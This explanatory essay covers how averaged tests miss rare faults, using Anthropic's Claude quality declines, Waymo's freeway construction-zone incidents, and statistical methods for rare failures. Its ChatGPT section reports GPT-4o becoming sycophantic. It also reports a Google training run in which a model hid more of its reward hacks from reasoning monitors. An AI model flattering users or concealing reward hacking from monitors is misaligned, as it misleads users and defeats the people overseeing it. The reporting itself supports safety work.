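| Misconfigured servers | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code |
| Compiler bug | August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The likeliest next token sometimes went missing |

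The routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had reached a wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too. Suppose 1,000 users send 100 requests each, and 0.8 percent of all requests go to wrong servers. If each request were routed independently, 55 percent of users would reach a wrong server at least once. If the routing were completely sticky, every request from 8 users would go to a wrong server, and the other 992 users would be unaffected. The average quality is the same in both cases. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, and some had many, so users could give opposite but accurate accounts of Claude's quality.

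### A workaround that hid a deeper bug

The bug had been present for months in the compiler, which translates program code into instructions for Google's AI chips, called TPUs. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that Claude occasionally dropped the most probable next token when its temperature was zero, the setting at which it should always choose that token. They added a workaround.

Anthropic's engineers later traced the problem to rounding. Claude calculated token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some of the operations to 32 bits for speed. Near 0.4, the 16-bit format can't distinguish 0.4012 from 0.4008, so two tokens with those probabilities could be tied in one part of the program but not in another. When this mismatch led to different results for which token was most probable, that token could be dropped.

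In August 2025, the engineers rewrote this code to fix the rounding problem and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in approximate top-k, a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the shortcut returned completely wrong results, when it should make mistakes only about improbable tokens, which hardly matter.

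This second bug was a dormant fault, and removing the workaround activated it. The engineers had good evidence that they had fixed the original cause but less evidence that it was the only cause of missing tokens, and the workaround had kept them from finding out. A test for missing tokens would have been a better basis for removing the workaround, though it could also have missed the bug, which came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method after finding that it no longer slowed the system much.

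### Why diagnosis took weeks

Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late that month. The company found the early reports hard to distinguish from the usual complaints, and a hypothetical example shows how that can happen. Suppose Claude gets a million requests a day, and 1 in 1,000 normal requests leads to a complaint, compared with 1 in 100 misrouted ones. Without a fault, the company gets 1,000 complaints a day. A fault that misroutes 0.8 percent of requests raises this to 1,072, an increase that would be easy to miss if the daily total often varies by 100. If the fault misroutes 16 percent, the total rises to 2,440. Complaints jumped on August 29, but the engineers didn't immediately connect the increase to that day's load-balancing change.

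The standard tests Anthropic runs on its models didn't show the decline. The company says it relied too heavily on noisy tests, and that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If a test scores only the final result, an answer in which Claude makes an error and then corrects it will get full marks, even though a user has to read through the error and wait for the correction.

Privacy rules also slowed the work. Anthropic limits when its engineers can look at conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't see the bad answers they needed to reproduce. Loosening the rules would have helped with this fault but weakened every user's privacy. Anthropic instead promised tools for investigating feedback that preserve privacy.

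The hardest part was probably that three separate faults, with different symptoms on different platforms, looked like one vague decline. This can make even a correct repair look like a failure. When engineers removed the misconfiguration on September 2, the stray characters stopped, but requests were still going to the wrong servers, so users still had reason to complain.

### How an average hides a local fault

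A test of the whole service needs an enormous number of questions to detect a fault that affects few requests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for comparing two models or versions. In its simplest form, with separate questions for each version, the number of tests per version is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (variance of A + variance of B) / δ²

Here δ is the difference to be detected, z₁ is 1.96 for a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (the test's statistical power). A pass-or-fail test with success rate p has a variance of p(1 − p).

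Assume that Claude normally succeeds on 80 percent of tests, and that a wrong server lowers this by 30 percentage points. If a share f of requests reaches such a server, the average falls by f × 30 points. The variance at an 80 percent success rate is 0.16, and using it for both groups gives n = 2.51 / δ²:

| Share of tests affected | Fall in the average | Tests needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.24 points | 436,000 |
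| 16% | 4.8 points | 1,090 |
| 100% (affected servers tested separately) | 30 points | 28 |

(Using each group's own variance gives 438,000, 1,180 and 36.) The requirement is inversely proportional to the square of the affected share, so the routing fault became 400 times easier to detect when it became 20 times more common.

The engineers could have tested the affected servers without suspecting them in advance, by sending tests through the normal system and recording which type of server answered each one. Since 0.8 percent of the tests would have reached the affected type, about 3,500 tests would have produced 28 there. Recording only the average would have required 436,000 tests per group.

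Breaking results down into more groups raises the chance of a false alarm. If engineers check 20 groups of servers at the 5 percent level, they have a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm even when every server works. Lowering the level to 0.25 percent per group brings the overall chance back to about 5 percent. Each group then needs about 54 tests instead of 28, or roughly 1,100 for all 20, which is still very few. Choosing the right groups is a bigger difficulty. Sorting results by model, for example, would have left good and bad Sonnet 4 servers in the same group.

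Miller also recommends asking both versions the same questions, which removes some of the noise because hard questions tend to be hard for both. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the number of tests needed. That helps with a moderate fault, but detecting one at 0.8 percent still takes 218,000 tests.

Related questions have the opposite effect. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, so the test was about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions. Sticky routing could do the same to a quality test. If engineers sent 1,000 questions in one long conversation, every question might go to the same server, with a 99.2 percent chance that the server was a good one.

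Many published comparisons of models leave out this kind of uncertainty. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for calculating it, reanalysed one public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

### Three product changes in spring 2026

The second decline again had three causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the product, each affecting a different part of its traffic:

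| Change | In effect | What went wrong | What tests had shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Users found Claude Code less intelligent | Slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits |
| Old reasoning cleared once from sessions idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | A bug cleared it again at every later turn | No problem |
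| Instruction to write more briefly | April 16 to April 20 | Coding quality fell | No decline |

Internal tests showed a small loss of intelligence in the first of the three cases, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* concludes that they caught none of the problems. Anthropic accepted the loss because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Users weighed this trade-off differently. They could have raised the thinking setting themselves, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see.

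The second problem was an ordinary software bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so it can refer back to why it made an edit. Once an affected session had been idle for an hour, the bug deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn. Claude kept working but became forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug.

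Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed Claude's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Staff took over a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic later asked two versions of Claude to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 didn't. This is encouraging, but Anthropic doesn't report how often Opus 4.7 raises false alarms, and a reviewer that flags enough harmless code will also flag a real bug.

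The third problem is closest to the statistical one. The new instruction limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in its final response unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested the instruction for several weeks without finding a decline. After complaints, Anthropic removed instructions one line at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop. If that means 3 percentage points, detecting it would take about 2,800 questions per version under the assumptions used above. HumanEval, a coding test, has 164 questions. With one run of each version, it would reliably detect only drops of about 12 points or more.

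A 3 percent drop on one test among many could also be due to chance. Anthropic removed the instruction immediately, which was sensible because removing it had little downside and was easy to reverse if the drop turned out to be noise.

### Canary releases and tests in production

A canary release gives a change to a small share of traffic for a limited time. Engineers compare that share with the rest, called the control, before they decide whether to continue. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on conventional software, a new version fails on 20 percent of requests but receives only 5 percent of the traffic, so the overall error rate is 1 percent instead of 20. Engineers could easily miss this on a chart of the whole service, but a chart for each version makes the problem obvious.

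Comparing both versions at the same time also avoids a common mistake. If engineers replace the old version on Monday and compare Monday's results with Sunday's, they may be measuring the difference between weekday and weekend users. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports the navigation app Waze's own estimate that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. Failures in that kind of software are usually easier to detect than a chatbot's.

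Anthropic already used canary groups in 2025, but engineers can detect only the problems they measure in a canary. A bad answer doesn't produce a server error, just as the bot scores of zero in the Cloudflare outage didn't. A fault can also affect only part of the canary's traffic. If 10 percent of requests come from sessions that have been idle for over an hour, and the success rate in those sessions falls by 30 points, the canary's average falls by 3 points. Engineers would then again need about 2,800 tests per group unless they measured idle sessions separately. A trial of newly started sessions would also have to last more than an hour to include any that had been idle that long.

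Google recommends perhaps no more than a dozen measures, because badly chosen ones cause false alarms and engineers start to ignore the results. It suggests starting with a very small canary to check only for crashes and failed requests, then using larger stages for subtler measures. For a chatbot, answer quality would belong in the later stages, where there is enough traffic to measure it.

Google warns that a response from the canary can change the user's next request, which may go to the control. In a chat, a bad answer stays in the conversation, so a faulty server's answer may make a healthy server do worse later. This makes the two groups look more alike than they are. Keeping each conversation in one group avoids the problem, but engineers then have to count conversations instead of requests as independent units.

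The load-balancing change shows why testing before a release isn't enough. A pre-release test of Sonnet 4 on correctly configured servers would have passed on both August 28 and August 30, because the change affected only where users' requests went. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, so that test questions would take the same route as users' requests.

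Those plans didn't prevent the second decline, but they concerned the servers that run the model, and the 2026 problems were in the product built around it. Anthropic then promised gradual rollouts and waiting periods for any change that might reduce intelligence, a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and wider use of the public version by its own staff. The last promise addresses a weakness that more tests wouldn't fix, because staff who use a different version can't notice the public version's faults.

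Customers can also watch for changes through the API. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues repeatedly request a single token and compare the average probabilities the model assigns. They found that this could detect one step of additional training, at a thousandth of the cost of existing methods. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats the problem as a statistical test with a limited budget, in which the user must balance false alarms against missed changes.

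Such monitoring can show that a model has changed but not whether it has become worse. Methods like that of Chauvin and colleagues also work only where the company reveals token probabilities. If 0.8 percent of traffic is affected, a monitor that sends one request an hour would reach a wrong server about once every five days. A monitor that queried the model directly would have missed the 2026 problems, because they affected only the products built on top of the model.

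### ChatGPT: a behaviour that no release test measured

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The change was not confined to a few servers or sessions, so averaging did not hide it, and more tests would not have solved the problem.

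OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that none of the evaluations it ran before releasing an update tracked sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related behaviour, such as emotional reliance, but that work hadn't yet become part of the release process. The evaluation results generally looked good, as did those of an A/B test that compared the reactions of a small number of users trying the new model with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like it.

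Within days, the company noticed that the model wasn't behaving as intended. This was clear by Sunday, April 27, and that night staff changed the model's instructions to limit the harm. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In an early explanation, OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. One rewarded the model during training for responses like those users had given a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Testing each change separately would miss this combined effect, just as it would miss the interacting uncertainties described at the start.

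The A/B test also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI used the same kind of signal to train the model and to judge it. If users reward flattery, training will increase it, and the increase will look like an improvement in the test. A larger A/B test would have measured users' approval more precisely and made the wrong conclusion look more certain.

Google has described a related effect in a model's written reasoning. Engineers read this reasoning for signs of reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning itself. Words related to hacking became 61 percent less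 frequent, which would have looked like a large improvement to an engineer who tracked only those words. But features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the unmentioned ones increased from 11 to 46. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

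### What informal warnings are worth

OpenAI had to weigh a few testers' unease against good results from formal tests. A good result is evidence against a particular flaw only if the flaw would probably have made the result worse. This is true even though the test results look like stronger evidence because they were more numerous and quantified.

Suppose that 5 percent of updates have a serious behavioural flaw such as sycophancy. Testers feel uneasy about 60 percent of the flawed updates and 10 percent of the sound ones. Users approve of 90 percent of the flawed updates, because flattery is pleasant, and 80 percent of the sound ones. A test designed for the flaw would pass 10 percent of flawed updates and 95 percent of sound ones. If each kind of evidence is otherwise independent, the chance of a flaw works out like this:

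| Evidence | Chance of a serious flaw |
|---|---|
| None yet | 5% |
| Testers are uneasy | 24% |
| Testers are uneasy, but users approve | 26% |
| Testers are uneasy, but a test for the flaw finds nothing | 3% |

These numbers are invented, but if the real ones are at all similar, users' approval shouldn't reassure anyone, since it slightly raises the risk of a problem. A relevant test would largely settle whether there is one.

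OpenAI has since promised to block releases based on such impressions, even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. In the example, about three quarters of the updates that made testers uneasy would still be sound, so blocking them all would waste a lot of work. A short delay to find out what bothers the testers, and to test for it, would waste much less. But someone would have to turn "slightly off" into something a test can measure, which OpenAI's testers had not yet done.

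Complaints from the public are harder to use. Users may have given the model a harder task, or may notice more mistakes after reading that other people are unhappy, so a thousand complaints can provide much less evidence than a thousand independent observations. Specific complaints are more useful. Thai characters in the middle of an English answer almost never appear by chance, so even a few such reports point to a fault, whereas a complaint that "it got worse" could have many causes. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users allowed it to find the 2026 problems.

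InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 of her Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). She found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. This pattern closely matches the causes Anthropic later identified, though Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim she made. Examining Claude's actions can reveal that it has stopped reading files before changing them, which ordinary evaluations can miss if most of the final code still works. However, she compared earlier work with later work, so a change in the tasks could explain part of the difference.

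InfoQ also describes a less careful informal test. A user thought the instruction to write briefly was still in place after Anthropic had withdrawn it, and wrote a small program to counteract it. The user reported better output, which InfoQ takes as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. This support is very weak because it is one person's impression, with no comparison and with several instructions changed at once.

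Users also know things about their work that a company can overlook. Anthropic called sessions left idle for over an hour a "corner case". In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post about Anthropic's account, Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. For someone who works like that, the bug could affect most of the day's work, even if it was rare across all users.

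A company that dismisses such reports may also receive fewer useful ones. According to Fortune (2026), several heavy users of Claude Code said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and some felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints. Users who leave stop sending feedback, and their unusual habits might have exposed the next fault.

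## Waymo's freeway suspension: estimating hazards that nobody listed

The bug in Claude Code affected only sessions left idle for over an hour, so it hardly changed average quality. Similarly, failures in construction zones may barely change a driverless car's overall safety record. On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they kept entering closed construction zones. Waymo's figures show 82 percent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. Both the regulator's concern and the company's figure can be justified, because construction zones account for very few of the millions of miles in the average.

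### Two suspensions in one year

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The Washington Times (2026) gives the number of times its cars entered closures in spring 2026, from a federal recall report, and Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) gives the November figure:

| Date in 2026 | Area | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 | Phoenix | 1 |
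| April 19 | Phoenix | 5 |
| May 18 | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 |
| November 5 | US 101 near Burlingame, California | 3 |

None of the 16 entries caused a collision or injury. Waymo paused freeway rides in May and in June recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The agency's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported in late July that the cars were about to return to freeways with updated software.

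So the November entries came after the repair. A day later, on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic while workers cleared debris. The DMV said the cars had kept entering construction zones "despite a prior restriction and corrective actions". The DMV's order became public on November 17, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and its service on ordinary streets continues.

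Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerns intersections where police direct traffic, and Waymo had already finished the update for it. The other concerns closed freeway lanes and still had no remedy at the end of the month. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recalls cover 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet. Before Waymo's cars return to freeways, the DMV wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. It has given no timeline, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

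### What 271 million miles can show

Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, or about 182 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,023. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an outside research group, found a similar reduction of 81 percent over about 50 million miles (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*). This is good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on ordinary streets.

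Waymo explains that the human benchmark leaves out freeways because its cars had driven too few miles on them for a comparison, so the figures are not evidence about freeways. They also count only crashes. If a car drives between the cones of a closed lane and back out without touching anything, it isn't counted, even if it passed close to a worker.

Including closures would barely have changed the average. Suppose that 1 mile in 100,000 runs through a closure, and that injury crashes are 1,000 times as common per mile there as elsewhere. Closures would then account for about 2,700 miles and add about two crashes to the 182, and the reduction would still round to 82 percent.

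The average also combines very different results. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. By city, the reduction in injury crashes ranged from 65 percent in Los Angeles to 90 percent in San Francisco. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths.

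Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raises a further problem in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo's software keeps changing, so many of the miles were driven on versions no longer in use. Waymo answers that its mileage has grown so fast that recent driving dominates the total, and that splitting the data by software version would leave too little in each part. This is a reasonable defence of the average, but it doesn't help with rare situations, where even the pooled data contain few examples.

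### What ISO 21448 asks of testing

The recall report describes software with the wrong priorities or an incomplete picture of the road, so the closure entries seem to fall under ISO 21448. That standard, which is the basis for the earlier grid of known and unknown hazards, requires different work for each kind.

Engineers can recreate a known hazard on a test track or in simulation, change the software, and check that the car now handles it. To find unknown hazards, they expose the car to varied conditions, such as long drives on public roads and randomly generated simulations, and add any they find to the known hazards. They also set an acceptable rate of harm and work out how much testing would support the claim that the car meets it.

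Whether a hazard is "known" depends on how specifically engineers describe it. Waymo knew about freeway closures by April 19, but "a closed lane" covers thousands of arrangements of cones, signs, trucks and ramps, and Waymo says the remaining problem arises in unusual circumstances. A team that marks "closed lanes" as known and repaired may still have missed many hazards of that kind. Fault trees have the same gap because they include only the causes that somebody thought of.

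### The rule of three

A simple estimate applies when nothing has gone wrong so far. If an event has probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

95% upper bound ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a car passes 3,000 closures without entering one, its entry rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If the fleet then meets 5,000 closures a week, it could still average up to five entries a week.

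None of the 16 entries led to a collision. With so few trials, the exact formula is more accurate than the rule's 3/n, and it gives an upper bound of 17 percent on the probability of a collision per entry. The record is therefore compatible with a rate of about one collision in every six entries.

Even that assumes independent trials, and the entries came in clusters. When several cars with the same software encounter the same cones, they are likely to make the same mistake, much as they all sent requests for help at once in the San Francisco blackout. If each of the four days counts as one trial, the upper bound rises to 53 percent. The same correction applies to successes. Suppose 30 cars each pass cleanly through the same 10 closures. If the 300 passes are independent, the rule gives a bound of 1 percent, but if all cars at a closure always behave alike, there are only 10 trials and the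 bound is 26 percent.

Software updates also weaken the estimate. Strictly, the count returns to zero with each update, because the earlier trials tested a different program. Engineers can argue that an update did not change the relevant behaviour, but an apparently harmless change can activate a dormant fault, as happened when Anthropic removed an old workaround in 2025.

If n miles pass with no harmful event of any kind, 3/n is an upper bound on the total rate of such events, whether they come from one hazard or 10,000 rare ones. A failure is evidence that other hazards exist, but engineers who repair the one that caused it are tempted to restart the count as though the record had been clean.

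### Good-Turing estimation

The rule of three bounds how often something goes wrong but not whether it will be something new. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for that question in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a company has 1,000 incident reports sorted into types, and 40 of the reports are of types that occur only once. Then:

chance that the next report is a new type ≈ types seen once / number of reports = 40 / 1,000 = 4%

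Of the 1,000 reports, 40 describe a type that appears in none of the other 999. A report picked at random therefore has a 4 percent chance of being the only one of its type, and the next report should be of a new type about as often. If another 15 types appear exactly twice, a standard approximation gives an uncertainty range of about 2.4 to 5.6 percent.

The method assumes that the reports are independent draws from a stable mix of hazards, and that analysts sort them consistently. Waymo's closure entries show how much the sorting matters:

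| How the analyst counts | Reports | Types seen once | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every closure entry is the same type | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Each day's closures are a separate type | 16 | 1 | 6% |
| The same, but each day is one report | 4 | 4 | 100% |

Sixteen entries are far too few for a serious estimate, but the same question arises with larger collections. An analyst who wants to know whether the existing repairs will cover the next incident should sort the entries by cause, because two that look alike on video may need different software changes.

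Repairs also break the assumption that the mix of incident types is stable. If engineers fix every type perfectly as soon as it appears, no type can occur twice, and the estimate is always 100 percent. That is correct, since any further incident would have to be new, but it doesn't show how soon one will come. The 4 percent is a share of reports, not a rate per mile, and it doesn't measure severity. The new type might be a scraped bumper or a car driving into a road crew.

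### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually have evidence from simulations, track tests and design reviews, which Bayesian inference can combine with the road record. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a full prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers at City, University of London developed for safety-critical software, needs only one or two claims that the engineers can defend. It then uses the prior that fits those claims but gives the most pessimistic answer.

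Suppose they are 90 percent confident, before any road trials, that the new software enters at most 1 closure in 10,000. They want to be 95 percent confident that the rate is no more than 1 in 1,000. The most pessimistic prior puts the 90 percent at exactly 1 in 10,000, the worst rate it allows, and the other 10 percent just above 1 in 1,000. A rate that barely misses the target is the hardest kind of failure to catch, because it produces so many clean trials. With θ for the prior confidence, ε for the claimed rate and p for the target, the confidence after n clean trials is at least:

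θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The number of clean trials required depends heavily on the prior claim:

| Prior confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean passes needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 75% | 2,050 |
| 50% | 3,270 |

The rule of three would require about 3,000. Earlier evidence therefore saves a lot of testing, but only if it is strong. The 90 percent figure may rest on simulations of closures that the engineers already knew about. If so, it leaves out the hazards that nobody listed, and the pessimistic arithmetic can't correct for that.

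Dependent trials cause the same problem as before, since 830 passes through a few sites are not 830 independent tests. A subtler problem is that carrying over the prior from an old software version can produce too much confidence, even if the new version is certainly at least as good. Say there was a 10 percent chance that the old version entered 1 closure in 100, and the update might have improved this to just over 1 in 1,000. A thousand clean passes would practically rule out the first rate but leave a 4 percent chance of the second, because a rarer fault takes more testing to find.

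### Koopman's heavy tail

Many developers improve a self-driving car by driving it until something goes wrong, fixing the problem and driving on. Philip Koopman, who called Waymo's blackout response a management failure, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that this works if a few hazards cause most of the trouble but fails if the hazards have a heavy tail. In a heavy tail, a large share of the total risk comes from a great many types of hazard, each too rare to turn up in testing.

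Two invented cars show the difference. Both start with one dangerous event per million miles, and engineers drive each for 100 million miles and perfectly repair every hazard they meet:

| | Few hazards | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hazards | 10 | 10,000 |
| Frequency of each | Once per 10 million miles | Once per 10 billion miles |
| Hazards found and repaired | About 10 | About 100 |
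| Dangerous events per million miles afterwards | Almost 0 | 0.99 |

The second team repairs ten times as many hazards and makes its car only 1 percent safer. It could have foreseen this with Good-Turing estimation if analysts had sorted the incidents from before any repairs by type. Each car would have produced about 100 incidents, with nearly every type repeated for the first car and hardly any repeated for the second.

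Waymo's recalls partly fit this picture. In 2024 its software could fail to avoid a pole, according to NHTSA. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. Later hazards included closed freeway lanes and hand signals from police. But a handful of recalls can't establish the shape of a distribution, and two of these hazards came back after a repair. Claims Journal reports that most of the school-bus violations under federal investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. Failing to repair a known hazard is probably an easier problem than an endless supply of new ones.

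Koopman's argument is also less damaging for a car that can handle unfamiliar things in general. If a car slows down and keeps its distance from anything it can't identify, it deals with thousands of hazards that nobody listed. Waymo argues that its crash rate would be higher if its cars couldn't handle most of the difficult situations that people meet. I think this is right for surprises common enough to affect crash counts, but it doesn't cover the rarer ones. Koopman advises that a car should be able to detect when it is facing a surprise, but a car with a blind spot may not. For example, if it mistakes a closed lane for an open one, nothing triggers it to slow down.

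### Forecasting rare failures of language models

Developers of language models face the same gap between testing and use: they may test a model on thousands of requests, then release it to answer billions. But they can measure how close a model came to failing. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have given the harmful answer a probability of one in a million, whereas a clean pass by a car shows only that it didn't fail, unless someone also measures the margin.

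In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test request would make the model produce a specified bad output, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They then looked only at the highest of these probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events such as record floods, predicts how this maximum should grow as the number of requests grows. In simplified form, every tenfold increase in requests multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor.

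With invented numbers, the highest probability is 1 in a billion among 100 requests and 1 in a million among 1,000. Counting zeros, that is a fall from 9 to 6, a factor of two thirds. Continuing the pattern gives a forecast:

| Requests | Highest probability of the bad output |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 460 |
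| 1,000,000 | 1 in 60 |

A test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly have shown no failures, and the rule of three would then have shown only that the average rate was below 0.3 percent. The forecast is that a million requests are likely to include at least one that produces the bad output fairly often.

Jones and colleagues could predict several kinds of bad behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. Their forecasts were usually within a factor of ten of the measured risk. That is accurate enough to judge whether a failure is likely to appear after release, but too rough to give its exact rate.

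*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) compares ways of estimating the chance of an output too rare to show up in ordinary sampling. Importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to cause the output, did better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both did better than plain sampling. The models were very small transformers, so the ranking may not hold for large ones.

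Both approaches need a description of the bad output before they start, so they estimate how often listed failures occur, not how many unlisted ones exist. They also assume that later requests resemble the tested ones. A smooth curve can't predict a separate group of requests that the sample missed entirely, such as those from attackers searching for a weakness. Similarly, a curve fitted to a car's behaviour in open lanes would be of little use for predicting its behaviour in closed ones.

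### Near misses, reports and outside testers

Near misses are traffic researchers' counterpart to those probabilities. Each time a car drives through a closure, Waymo could record how close it came to a cone or a worker and how late it chose the correct lane. A late choice is a warning even if the car ends up in the right place. Near misses are much more common than crashes, so a change shows up sooner. Estimating a crash rate from them takes more care, because the ratio of crashes to near misses can differ between an empty closure at night and one full of workers.

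The federal crash reports that Waymo uses for its safety figures record physical contact, including minor scrapes, but they don't cover a car that enters a closed area without hitting anything. Some of the public evidence came from people who happened to be there. In May, a frightened passenger posted an account of his ride through a construction zone, and in November, video of the car near the police patrol spread widely. Such accounts and videos can reveal a hazard that the company hadn't listed, but they are a poor measure of how often it occurs, because people film more incidents once robotaxis are in the news.

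Outside testers can add something that neither mileage nor viral videos provide, which is an estimate of what everyone has missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a first catch and counting the marked fish in a second. Applied to hazards, the formula is:

estimated total = found by team A × found by team B / found by both

If Waymo's engineers found 40 hazardous closure layouts, an outside team found 30, and 20 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together the teams would have found 50 distinct layouts, leaving about 10 that neither had found. The estimate assumes that the teams search independently. If both think of the same obvious layouts, the overlap will be large and the estimate too low. An outside team that uses Waymo's list of scenarios would therefore add little.

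Outsiders can also help check repairs. Waymo believed its school-bus and construction-zone updates had fixed problems that then recurred. A regulator could ask a road-maintenance contractor to lay out closures that Waymo's engineers have never seen, and have the cars drive through them with specialists at the wheel. Driving once through each of fifty different layouts would reveal more than driving 1,000 times through the same five. Even if there were no entries in those fifty passes, the regulator could conclude only that the entry rate for layouts of that kind was probably below 6 percent, so the DMV would still need to monitor the cars after the freeways reopened.
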